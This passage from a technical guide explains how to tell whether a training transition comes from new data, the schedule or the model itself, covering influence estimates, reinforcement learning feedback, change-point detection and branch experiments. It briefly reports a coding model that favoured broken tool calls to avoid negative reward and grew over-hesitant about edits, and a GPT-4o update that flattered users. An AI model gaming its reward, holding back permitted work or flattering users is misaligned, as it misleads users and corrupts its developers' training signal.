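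Few developers store the weights at every step, so the practical version adds up the same products at saved checkpoints, as if the model had trained on the example at each of them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this gives two identical examples the same score even if they arrived at different times. Garima and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because the order would be different in another run. But someone diagnosing a stream needs to know the order. They can recover some of it by using only the checkpoints closest to the example's arrival, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

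### Leaving an example out of one step

TracIn records the immediate effect of an update, and later training may undo it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated how much of the effect is left at the end. Imagine repeating the run with example $z$ removed from step $s$ only and every other batch unchanged. The step-specific leave-one-out effect is the resulting increase in test loss, and for plain gradient descent it is approximately

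$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(w_T,z')^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(w_s,z).$$

Here $w_T$ are the final weights, $\nabla\ell(w,z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at weights $w$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss on batch $k$. The product in brackets describes how later training changes the effect of the original update. The effect persists in flat directions. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.001, each later step removes 0.1% of the remaining effect, so about 37% is left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

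Later examples that resemble $z$ tend to curve the loss in the directions in which $z$ moved the parameters, which erases its separate contribution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing, which influences the final model less if many similar texts follow it. If the stream keeps delivering code, the first code batches may therefore get low scores even if they started the change, because the model would have learned the same things from the next ones. Wang and colleagues' method can also calculate the effect on a checkpoint just after the transition, which gives a better idea of what started it.

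Wang and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile. Batches from the very beginning had a large influence on the final model, and those from the long early-to-middle period had little. After that, influence rose steadily the later a batch arrived, even after dividing by the learning rate. A new mixture added near the end would therefore score high partly because it came late. If the new mixture still contains some old data, comparing old and new examples from the same steps avoids this effect of timing.

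The paper compares the approximation with real retraining only on a small digit-recognition network, where the two matched well. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are generally trained with Adam.

Retraining is an imperfect standard of truth because a tiny change in a model's weights can alter its later predictions. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model by a relative amount of about $10^{-5}$, then continued training it on the same batches as an unaltered copy. Starting from step 2,000, the two models disagreed on 35.7% of their top next-token predictions after 200 steps, although their losses were nearly the same. They gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics, though both were 56% accurate. Starting from step 4,000, no answers differed.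 A 1.5-billion-parameter model was less sensitive, with disagreement of about 2%.

Leaving out one example also changes the weights slightly, and at a sensitive checkpoint almost any change could flip a single answer, whatever the example contained. Average loss is a safer outcome to measure than individual answers. Removing random examples at the same step shows how much change to expect by chance. *TRAP* (2026) similarly notes that comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it is correct on average, but noisy for a single pair.

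### Opposite effects that cancel in a sum

An example can help at one time and harm at another, as "dog" did for "cat" in the small linear network. Suppose it lowers a test loss by 0.05 over the first 5,000 steps and raises it by 0.04 over the next 5,000, for a total score of 0.01. Another example that lowers the loss by 0.005 in each period has the same total. Someone using only these totals to find the cause of a transition at step 4,000 would miss that the first example had a much larger effect at that time. The Bayesian influence function avoids adding these effects together when researchers compute it separately at each checkpoint, which is how Lee and colleagues found that an example's influence can change sign.

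*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) introduces a score for a training example's effect during a chosen window of training. The score estimates how much higher the test loss would be without the example at the end of the window, minus the same difference at the start. Scores for successive windows add up to the example's effect over the whole run. The rankings of examples early and late in training had a correlation of only 0.18 in a small network trained on handwritten digits, compared with 0.57 in one trained on newsgroup posts.

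Strong reversals may still be uncommon. Xu and Wu also removed 256 examples individually, each from one pass at a time. In every combination of model and data set, most examples (65% to 98%) kept a stable influence relative to the others. All these models were much smaller than a language model and trained for many passes.

Effects from different data can also cancel within a single step. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) split the change in a text's loss at each step into contributions from each example in the batch, from momentum, and from weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. The split is exact for AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. For the Pythia models, they had to simulate updates at the public checkpoints and leave out momentum because the optimizer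 states were not available.

They studied texts that the models had memorised word for word. For those that occurred more than five times in the training data, each occurrence lowered the loss, and from about step 256 onward the other data tended to raise it again. For memorised texts with five or fewer occurrences, the other data raised the loss little on average. A flat loss curve can therefore result from two strong effects that cancel out. If a new mixture omits the repeated text, the model may forget it quickly, more because the text is no longer repeated than because of anything harmful in the new data.

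### Progress toward the final weights

All these scores need a chosen test, and the ranking of examples depends on it. Nishida and colleagues measure influence without one. They count a batch as influential if it moves the weights closer to where training ended. With $w^*$ as the final weights and $\Delta_t=w_{t+1}-w_t$ as the update, the influence of batch $B_t$ is

$$\lVert w^*-w_t\rVert^2-\lVert w^*-w_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\,\Delta_t\cdot(w^*-w_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2.$$

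The first term on the right is large if the update points toward the final weights. The second is a penalty for the update's size. Assuming plain gradient descent, the total can be divided among the examples in the batch, and each example's share can be estimated from saved checkpoints. In the smallest Pythia model, the correlation between these estimates and the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

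They applied the measure to six sizes of Pythia and twelve PolyPythias runs with different random seeds. For each interval between checkpoints, they drew 100 examples from each of 26 topics so that common topics would not dominate. During the first half of training in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, texts on science and computing were prominent among the 5% with the lowest influence. Later they became more common in the top 5%, and literature became more common in the bottom 5%.

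This shift from literature to STEM data happened in randomly ordered text with a constant mixture, so a change in the mixture did not cause it. It could be intrinsic or come from the learning-rate schedule. Many developers add mathematics and code late in training, and in those runs the same shift would look like a response to the new data.

But the evidence for the shift is uneven. At the bottom of the ranking, the models with at least 410 million parameters behaved similarly, but in the two smaller ones the share of STEM texts rose toward the end. At the top, the six sizes did not all change in the same direction. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly.

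The results were very similar across the PolyPythias runs that differ only in their initial weights, and slightly less similar across those that differ only in data order, so random seeds do not greatly affect the measure. But the models in these runs all have 160 million parameters, a size at which STEM texts became more common at the bottom late in training. The runs therefore don't show whether the shift in the larger models is equally stable.

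Progress toward the final weights also differs from learning a particular skill. Nishida and colleagues calculated TracIn-style scores for four topics and found that the results varied by topic, and the shift from literature to STEM did not consistently appear.

### Streams that never end

An endless stream has no final weights, and if a changing stream does stop, its last weights reflect the data that happened to come last. Suppose one weight rises from 0 to 3 on old data and then falls to 1 on new data. If a step is scored by how much it reduces the squared distance to a reference weight, a step from 1.5 to 1.6 on the way up scores −0.11 relative to the end of the run and +0.29 relative to the peak. The score relative to the end would make the old data seem unhelpful only because the data later changed.

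Nishida and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by replacing the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, with earlier ones:

| Reference checkpoint | Average rank correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.55 |
| 70,000 | −0.17 |
| 120,000 | 0.57 |
| 140,000 | 0.997 |

The average covered five intervals, four of which began after step 30,000. In those four, the earliest reference came from a point in training that the model had already passed, so returning to old weights counted as progress. This probably explains part of the negative correlation, and a reference that always comes from later in training than the model might work better.

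A natural choice is a rolling reference, such as the checkpoint 20,000 steps later, though Nishida and colleagues did not test one. The score would then describe how a batch contributed to where the model was heading over the next 20,000 steps. Scores would be available only after those steps, and they would no longer add up to the total distance covered. Moving the reference could also make the scores jump without any change in the weights or the batch. Scoring the neighbouring intervals against both the old and the new reference would reveal these measurement changes.

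A rolling reference causes another problem just before the data change. If code arrives at step 20,000, the reference for a batch at step 10,000 is a checkpoint that has already trained on code for 10,000 steps. The influence of old text could therefore start to fall long before any code enters the stream, which would make the decline look intrinsic. Taking the reference for batches before the change from a branch that continues on the old data avoids this.

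## When the model helps to produce its own training data

A branch can continue on old data because that data does not depend on what the model does, but in reinforcement learning the training data depends on the model's actions. The model, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, to make well-rewarded actions more likely. As the policy changes, the agent gets into different situations, and these supply its next training data. A shift in the stream may therefore be a result of the model's development rather than its cause.

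*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) describes all learning as one loop, in which the learner produces an output, the environment produces the next observation, and the learner updates. In ordinary pretraining, the next batch is the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning it depends on the model's output, so "had the data distribution stayed as it was" can mean two things. Either the environment keeps its rules and the data change with the policy, or the data themselves stay the same. If a new ability develops in an unchanged environment, but only because earlier progress brought the agent new experiences, it can be intrinsic in the first sense and data-driven in the second. Anyone diagnosing the change therefore has to specify whether they are holding the environment's rules or the data fixed.

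### Shifts that a model causes in its own data

Besides the coding model it updates every few hours, Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

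The September 2025 version of Cursor Tab (dated from C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions and far fewer rejected ones. Someone who saw only the stream might conclude that users had become more willing to accept suggestions.

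Measurement change can also affect the acceptance rate. Suppose users would accept 60% of suggestions in half of all situations and 10% in the other half. A model that always makes a suggestion has an acceptance rate of 35%. If training stops it from suggesting anything in the second half, the rate rises to 60%, although no suggestion has improved. The stream then contains almost no information about the second half, including whether users have become more willing to accept suggestions there.

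Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, changed its training data in less welcome ways. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed file-read command. Training then favoured broken calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward. Failures disappeared from the training data, much as they would have if the model had improved. The model also increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward. In the stream, this fall could look like a change in users' requests.

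### A fixed environment as the reference

For an agent, the environment can take the place of a fixed probe set. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, measure each checkpoint by its regret,

$$G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the average total reward of the policy with weights $w$, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest average that any weights could achieve. Rewards count for less the later they arrive. Each checkpoint meets different situations because it acts differently, but the starting positions and the environment's responses follow the same rules every time. The regret therefore depends only on the weights, and a change in it can't come from a change in the measurement.

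Their environment is an 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and an episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the other 60%. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, which trained only on episodes it generated with its current weights. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the team could calculate the regret exactly.

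Regret fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. Elliott and colleagues also estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) with regret in place of the loss, for 25 runs:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 | 47 |
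| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Elliott and colleagues also define a phase 2a, in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. Their estimate of complexity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), rose rapidly at each transition, as they had predicted by extending singular learning theory from loss to regret. They chose the main settings because these produced two transitions most often. With some other settings, the policy went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. In phase 3, the LLC drifted down in every run while the policy hardly changed, so complexity can fall without any visible change in behaviour.

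The rules of the grid imply a large shift in the data at the last transition. A mouse that moves only up and left can reach randomly placed cheese in about 29% of cases. In phase 2b, about 42% of all episodes therefore run until the time limit, and in phase 3 almost none do. The new policy causes this shift, while the environment stays the same. Someone who treated the log of episodes as an outside stream would see the data change abruptly just as the new ability appeared, and would probably attribute the ability to the data by mistake.

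The phases are still intrinsic only relative to one environment. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of randomly placed cheese and the discount factor, which sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. Raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.98 delays phase 2b by about 250 training steps, according to their fitted formula. They recommend using the same regret function to estimate the LLC of every model when comparing models from different settings.

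A deployed model has no such fixed environment, because its environment includes its users. Researchers can simulate that environment, but Jackson and colleagues point out that in coding, the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### Reweighting episodes from earlier policies

Running every checkpoint in the environment can be expensive, so it is tempting to reuse recorded episodes. Their plain average measures the policies that produced them, not the current one. Elliott and colleagues' theory corrects for this by giving each episode an importance weight:

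$$\hat G(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,g_i,\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{w_i}(a_t\mid o_t)}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the regret of episode $i$, and $\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The denominator is the same probability under the weights $w_i$ that produced the episode. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the estimate can be computed without them, and it is correct on average.

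Suppose the old policy goes left half the time and the current one goes left 75% of the time. Each step to the left multiplies an episode's weight by 1.5, and each step to the right multiplies it by 0.5. After 20 steps, an episode that went left throughout has a weight of about 3,300, while one with ten steps each way has a weight of 0.06, so a few rare episodes dominate the average. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 old episodes are only as informative as about 115 new ones. With 50 steps, they are less informative than a single new one.

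If the old policy never takes an action, reweighting can't make up for the missing data. The ideal phase 2b policy never moves right or down, so its episodes contain no information about what happens when the mouse makes those moves, which phase 3 depends on. A real network gives them a small probability, so the few episodes that contain them would have enormous weights. Until one is sampled, the estimate can look stable but be badly wrong. This makes reweighting least reliable across a change of stage, which is where a researcher most needs it. The gridworld experiments don't test the method, because they used only fresh episodes and exact regret.

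Cursor largely avoids the problem by collecting new data after each update. But then no two checkpoints are trained on the same data, so comparing them requires a separate fixed test.

### Training a second learner on a recorded stream

Another approach is to record one learner's stream and train a second learner on it, so that the second learner's actions can't affect its data. Psychologists call this a yoked design. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement, and only that one developed normal vision.

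Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same with agents that play Atari video games. Each agent's network estimates the value of every action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive, or "tandem", agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order. It generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks' highest-valued actions differed in over 75% of situations, on average across 57 games.

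Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, extended the design to 31 tasks, most of them in simulated robotics, with agents that learn to predict their environment and practise inside those predictions. They added an agent that draws on the active agent's whole record from the start, in random order. The two studies together tested these conditions:

| Second learner's start | Its data | Typical result |
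|---|---|---|
| New random weights | The first learner's batches in the same order | Worse, often much worse |
| New random weights | The first learner's whole record, shuffled | Often worse, but sometimes faster at first |
| Copy of a trained agent | New episodes from that agent's frozen policy | Rapid collapse in all but the easiest games |
| Copy of a trained agent | A frozen record of recent episodes | Slower collapse |
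| New random weights | Half its own episodes, half the first learner's | No gap |

The collapses are the most striking result because the copies already played well. With the frozen policy, the data distribution stayed constant and matched what the copies' own policy had just produced. A drop in performance during reinforcement learning can therefore come from a lack of feedback, without any shift in the data.

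Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem to actions that are rare in the record. If the passive network overrates one, the agent takes it and gets into situations that the record barely covers. An active agent makes the same kind of mistake, but the disappointing result enters its training data and corrects the estimate. Giving the passive network the active network's training targets closed only a small part of the gap, whereas more random actions in the record narrowed it substantially. In one maze, Chen and colleagues found that the record contained a median of 650 visits to the places on the active agent's final path, but only 37 to those on the tandem agent's.

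A little feedback can make a large difference, so a stream that consists mostly of old recordings can still depend on it. In the Atari games, replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's data with its own episodes narrowed the gap considerably. Chen and colleagues found that 10% was enough to restore performance, and that 5.67% was enough on average if the agent collected data only when its recent episodes looked unfamiliar.

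A researcher could investigate what causes a stage by training one new learner on the recorded batches in order and another on the same record shuffled. If the stage appears in the first learner, it doesn't require the learner's own feedback, although shifts in the record may still have caused it. If it also appears in the second at about the same step, those shifts weren't necessary either. A missing stage is harder to interpret, because the learner may have acquired the knowledge and still act badly. Testing all the learners on the same fixed situations, as well as in the environment, helps to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to act on it. Chen and colleagues measured each agent's prediction errors on its own test episodes, so part of the difference between agents may come from the situations they reached.

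The design can also isolate the direct effect of the learning-rate schedule. A higher learning rate affects an agent directly, but it also changes what the agent does, and therefore what data it gets. If two passive learners train on the same record with different learning rates, the difference between them reflects only the direct effect. Learning passively handicaps both, so the handicap largely cancels out, unless one learning rate makes it worse. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest such comparisons for learning algorithms in general. They tried one alternative algorithm, which did better than the original in some games and worse in others.

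### What can still be tested with real users

Researchers can't replay a user, because a different answer from the model would have led to a different reply, but they can still train on recorded conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) improves models with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by comparing a model's original behaviour with what it would have done after seeing the user's next message. Every branch can receive the same conversations, regardless of what it learns during training.

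If feedback has to continue, developers can keep an older model in use to check whether an outside cause shifted the stream. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. Its developers trained it on recorded conversations and then ran a four-week test in which some users got the new model and others the previous one. Suppose that in such a test complaints fall from 20% to 17% of conversations with a frozen older model, and from 20% to 12% with a model that keeps updating. Three of the eight points then come from outside causes and five from the updates, provided that users are assigned at random and the two groups don't influence each other.

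The outcome measure should be separate from the model's training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Small user tests, which relied partly on the same ratings, looked good, as did most other evaluations. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI could not tell how much each change contributed because it had no branches that left out one change at a time.

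Freezing data collection tests whether a stage needs data from the changed model. The developer keeps an old version in use, continues to train a copy on the old version's conversations, and checks whether the stage still appears in the copy. If it does, feedback wasn't necessary. If it doesn't, the stage may need feedback, but the Atari collapses suggest that training without feedback could instead have damaged the copy. A gentler test is to vary the share of training data that comes from the copy itself, for example from 0% to 10% to 50%. If the stage comes steadily earlier as the share grows, feedback probably contributes to it.

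Some systems alternate between collecting data and training, which allows a more direct comparison. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes rounds in which a deployed model collects experience, trains on it and is deployed again. Between two rounds, a developer could randomly assign users to the old or the updated model, collect data from both groups at the same time, and then train two copies of the updated checkpoint, one on each dataset. Everything outside the model is the same for both datasets, so the difference between the trained copies estimates how much the model's last change affects its next one through the data.

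## Diagnosing a suspected stage step by step

The methods need very different amounts of compute. Rescoring saved checkpoints requires no training, while Elgaar and Amiri used about 2,730 GPU-hours to train a 410-million-parameter model. At the same rate, three branches of 2,000 steps each would take about 115 GPU-hours. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute and continue only while the answer is still unclear.

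| Step | Result that ends the inquiry | Result that sends it on |
|---|---|---|
| Date the change | It is within the usual variation between checkpoints | It stands out from that variation |
| Compare the date with the logs | A bug explains it, and fixing the bug removes it | Data or schedule changed at or before that date, or nothing in the logs explains it |
| Rescore on fixed probes | It disappears, so it was a measurement change | It remains on at least one probe set |
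| Compute refined coefficients | None, because they only suggest where to look | Any |
| Run short branches | The branch with old data and old schedule changes in the same way at the same time, so the change is intrinsic | The branches differ |
| Repeat with other seeds | The difference is no larger than the spread between seeds, or it holds up and nobody needs to know which examples matter | It holds up, and someone needs to know which examples matter |
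| Attribute and remove examples | Removing the suspected examples has a larger effect than removing random ones | It does not, so the verdict covers only the mixture until better candidates turn up |

If neither the data distribution nor the schedule has changed since the run began, any change that remains on fixed probes is intrinsic by definition, and the researcher needs no branches. This conclusion holds only if the data arrived in random order.

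### Dating the change

Most change-point methods look for jumps in a signal that is otherwise flat. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, warn that most of them are also sensitive to correlation between neighbouring measurements. They are therefore poorly suited to training curves, which drift and whose neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their history. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) gives an example using measurements from a borehole. A standard method found far too many change points, while a method that modelled both the drift and the correlation gave a much more reasonable result. A simpler precaution is to raise the penalty for each extra change point and see which ones remain.

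A few straight segments often fit a training curve better. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted such segments to a score for induction heads. They took the first bend as the onset and the slope after it as the speed of the transition. In six training setups with three seeds each, the onset varied little between seeds.

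They also found that the onset depends on batch size and input length. By their fitted formula, doubling the batch size makes the onset 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. If two runs use different batch sizes, the same transition can look early on one measure and late on the other, so the onset should be recorded in both steps and tokens.

The estimated date of a change needs a range. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests*, find one by starting from any estimate and testing smaller and smaller windows around it. In each window, they shuffle the observations many times to see whether the real order is unusual. When the order no longer looks unusual, they report the previous, larger window. The method assumes a single change, with observations on each side that could come in any order, so it does not apply to a falling loss curve.

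It could be used on a different series, though, the loss of one frozen checkpoint on each successive training batch. The weights are constant, so this series has no learning trend, and batches from a well-shuffled mixture are interchangeable. The result would be a date range for when the data changed, which a researcher could compare with the date when the model changed.

To judge whether a change is larger than the usual variation, a researcher can first compare it with the variation between the run's last checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Variation between a run's last checkpoints predicted variation between runs well ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). This mainly helps show which tests are noisy. The two kinds of variation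 need not be equal in size, and scores may vary more in the middle of training, when the learning rate is higher.

### False alarms from watching many metrics

Suppose a developer watches 20 metrics at 154 checkpoints, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing happens during the run, about 31 alarms will go off. Some of them will probably fall near a change in the data.

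Waiting for a strong signal doesn't fully solve this. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider someone who watches until the first alarm and then reports it. If nothing ever changes, every such report is false, even when the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. They propose dividing the acceptable error by the expected monitoring time. An acceptable error of 5% over 154 checkpoints allows about 0.03% per checkpoint for all the metrics together.

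An alarm also doesn't show when the change began, as Saha and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. It is a reason to date the change using the whole series.

The researcher can split the probe questions into two halves, look for changes on one and measure their size on the other. This takes little effort and removes flukes that come from particular questions, but flukes of the training run will still appear in both halves. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for people who analyse ozone records, recommends looking at nearby stations when no known event explains a change point. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are another test of the same ability and another run with a different seed.

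### What the logs have to contain

In Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, the training loss of a 32-billion-parameter model suddenly moved to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, although the data mixture had not changed. The validation loss was steady, which suggested that the incoming data had shifted rather than the model. The team blamed its shuffling method, which could leave related texts close together. They restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the problem went away. They also replaced some of the mathematics data, so the restart did not isolate the effect of the new shuffle.

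A log of mixture weights would not have shown this shift, because the weights were constant. The data the model gets can also differ from the recipe. In the same run, the Marin team had removed a file of test questions from its data preparation, but the training cluster still had an old copy. The leaked questions were in an unusual format, and the team concluded that training on them had made the model worse at the standard version of the test. Settings can also differ from the plan. A filter that limited large updates was accidentally off for a few thousand steps.

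The following records make the later steps possible:

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The identity and order of the examples in every batch, with checksums of the files | Finding bad shuffles and leaks, and removing chosen examples later |
| Mixture weights at every step | Dating changes in the data |
| The learning rate, batch size and other settings actually in use, with the code version | Dating changes in the schedule and finding bugs |
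| Full checkpoints just before each planned change, with the optimizer and random-number states | Starting branches |
| Unused text from the old mixture | Continuing on old data |
| A random part of each new slice, withheld from training | Providing a fair control for the rest of the slice |
| Frozen probe sets, with their prompts and grading model | Comparing checkpoints |

Full checkpoints take up the most space per copy. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, the weights and both running averages take about 96 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a dozen checkpoints around a boundary would need a little over a terabyte. Marin kept permanent checkpoints of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and deleted the more frequent temporary ones, but temporary checkpoints next to a boundary are worth keeping.

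It also helps to mark changes in the data and training setup on the loss curve. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) labels the batch-size increase and every switch of data mixture on an unsmoothed curve. If several changes happened together, their timing can't show which one was the cause. For example, at about the same time as Marin moved its smaller model to new hardware, it tripled the batch size, raised the learning rate, switched to another type of schedule and corrected a setting for how the model represents word positions.

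### From fixed probes to removal

A real change on a fixed probe can still have a trivial explanation. When Marin doubled the length of the periods in which it lowered the learning rate, the loss fell on some probe sets but rose on others, including posts from Twitter and Reddit. The texts in those sets ended with a space, unlike the training texts, and the longer periods had lowered the probability the model gave to that ending. The loss therefore rose even though the model had not forgotten how people write on those sites. Checking which tokens account for a change takes a few minutes and can make a set of branches unnecessary.

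Refined coefficients come next because they need no retraining, but a researcher with little time can skip them.

The Marin team used short branches to choose data for the end of training. Each branch lowered the learning rate while training on a mixture of 70% original data and 30% data from a new source, and a control did the same on the original data alone. The supposedly better sources lowered the loss on similar text, but none beat the control on tasks until the team also added a collection of worked tasks.

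When repeating branches with other seeds, it helps to look at the individual results before averaging them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs can fall into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that does not. If half the runs score 10% and half score 90%, no run is near the 50% average, so the share of runs that acquired the ability is more informative.

Attribution comes last because it only identifies which examples were responsible. Searching for them is of little use until comparing the branches has shown that the new data had an effect.

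### An invented case: data and learning rate change together

The numbers in this case are invented. At step 20,000 a developer adds code to a stream of web text and raises the learning rate. By step 22,000 the loss on a fixed code probe has fallen by 0.10. The probe did not change, so this is not a measurement change, and the logs can't separate two events at the same step. The researcher therefore runs four branches from step 20,000 to step 22,000, with these changes in loss:

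| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| New data | −0.15 | −0.10 |

Suppose the final loss of each branch varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. All the branches start from the same checkpoint, so the intrinsic term contains one noisy result, the data and schedule terms contain two each, and the interaction contains four. With one run per branch, the four-branch formulas give:

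| Source | Contribution | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic development | −0.02 | 0.010 |
| Schedule | +0.08 | 0.014 |
| Data | −0.13 | 0.014 |
| Interaction | −0.03 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to the observed −0.10. The data effect is about nine times its standard error and the schedule effect nearly six times, so both are clear. Intrinsic development is only twice its standard error and the interaction 1.5 times, so either could be due to chance. Four seeds per branch would halve the standard errors, and if the estimates stayed the same, these two effects would be hard to attribute to chance.

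The new code lowered the loss, but the higher learning rate offset part of the gain. The data changed the loss by −0.13 under the old schedule and −0.16 under the new one, both larger drops than the −0.10 that the developer saw. If the higher learning rate had raised the loss by a further 0.10, the probe would have shown no change, and nobody would have investigated.

### When the new data only hastened the change

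Now suppose the researcher runs the two branches with the old schedule for another 2,000 steps. The new-data branch made its jump around step 21,000, and the old-data branch makes the same jump around step 23,000.

| Step | New data | Old data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 22,000 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 24,000 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The new data hastened a transition that was coming anyway, by about 2,000 steps. A researcher who stops at step 22,000 will call the change data-driven, and one who looks only at step 24,000 will call it intrinsic. Each is right about that horizon but misses the change in timing. If the old-data branch had not jumped by the end, the researcher could say only that the new data either caused the transition or hastened it by more than the time observed.

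Experiments on small models make this verdict plausible. In *Patterning*, induction heads formed without extra weight on repeated patterns, but they formed sooner with it. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified attention model to find the one relevant token in a sequence. Showing that token twice instead of once roughly halved the initial plateau. Making one token unusually common across the training examples also shortened the plateau, but learning was slower later on, so a branch with an early lead can fall behind.

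The measured delay can depend on whether a researcher dates the transition by its onset or by when the score crosses a threshold. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of text with repeated pairs of tokens, the induction score climbed faster, but its onset did not move significantly. A steeper climb reaches any fixed threshold sooner, so a researcher who used only a threshold would report that the data had made the transition happen earlier. Reporting both dates avoids this confusion.

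Judging a delay of 2,000 steps requires knowing how much the timing varies between runs, which the spread of 0.01 in the loss doesn't show. On a small artificial task, *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that the wait before a transition averaged 10,867 steps over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3,349. With that much variation, it would take about 23 runs per condition for a delay of 2,000 steps to equal two standard errors. Branches from a shared checkpoint probably vary less, because most of the wait is over before they split, but this needs to be measured. If their standard deviation were 500 steps, the delay would be nearly five standard errors with only three runs per condition.

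The two branches should also end up with similar mechanisms. In *Patterning*, normally trained models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with four times the weight on induction patterns often had three. So data can both speed up a transition and change its result, and a single loss curve may not show the change in result.

### With only public checkpoints

Someone outside the developer's team often has the weights and a published description of training, but not the optimizer states or data order. They can still narrow the change down to the interval between two checkpoints, compare its timing with the published data mixtures and schedule, rescore every checkpoint on their own probes, and compute refined coefficients. If the training text is public, they can also estimate influence without retraining, as Nishida and colleagues did. To compare seeds, they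 depend on runs that others have released, such as PolyPythias.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models came to choose the repeated name more often than the correct one. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it later recovered. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell throughout, so a chart of the loss would not have shown the dip.

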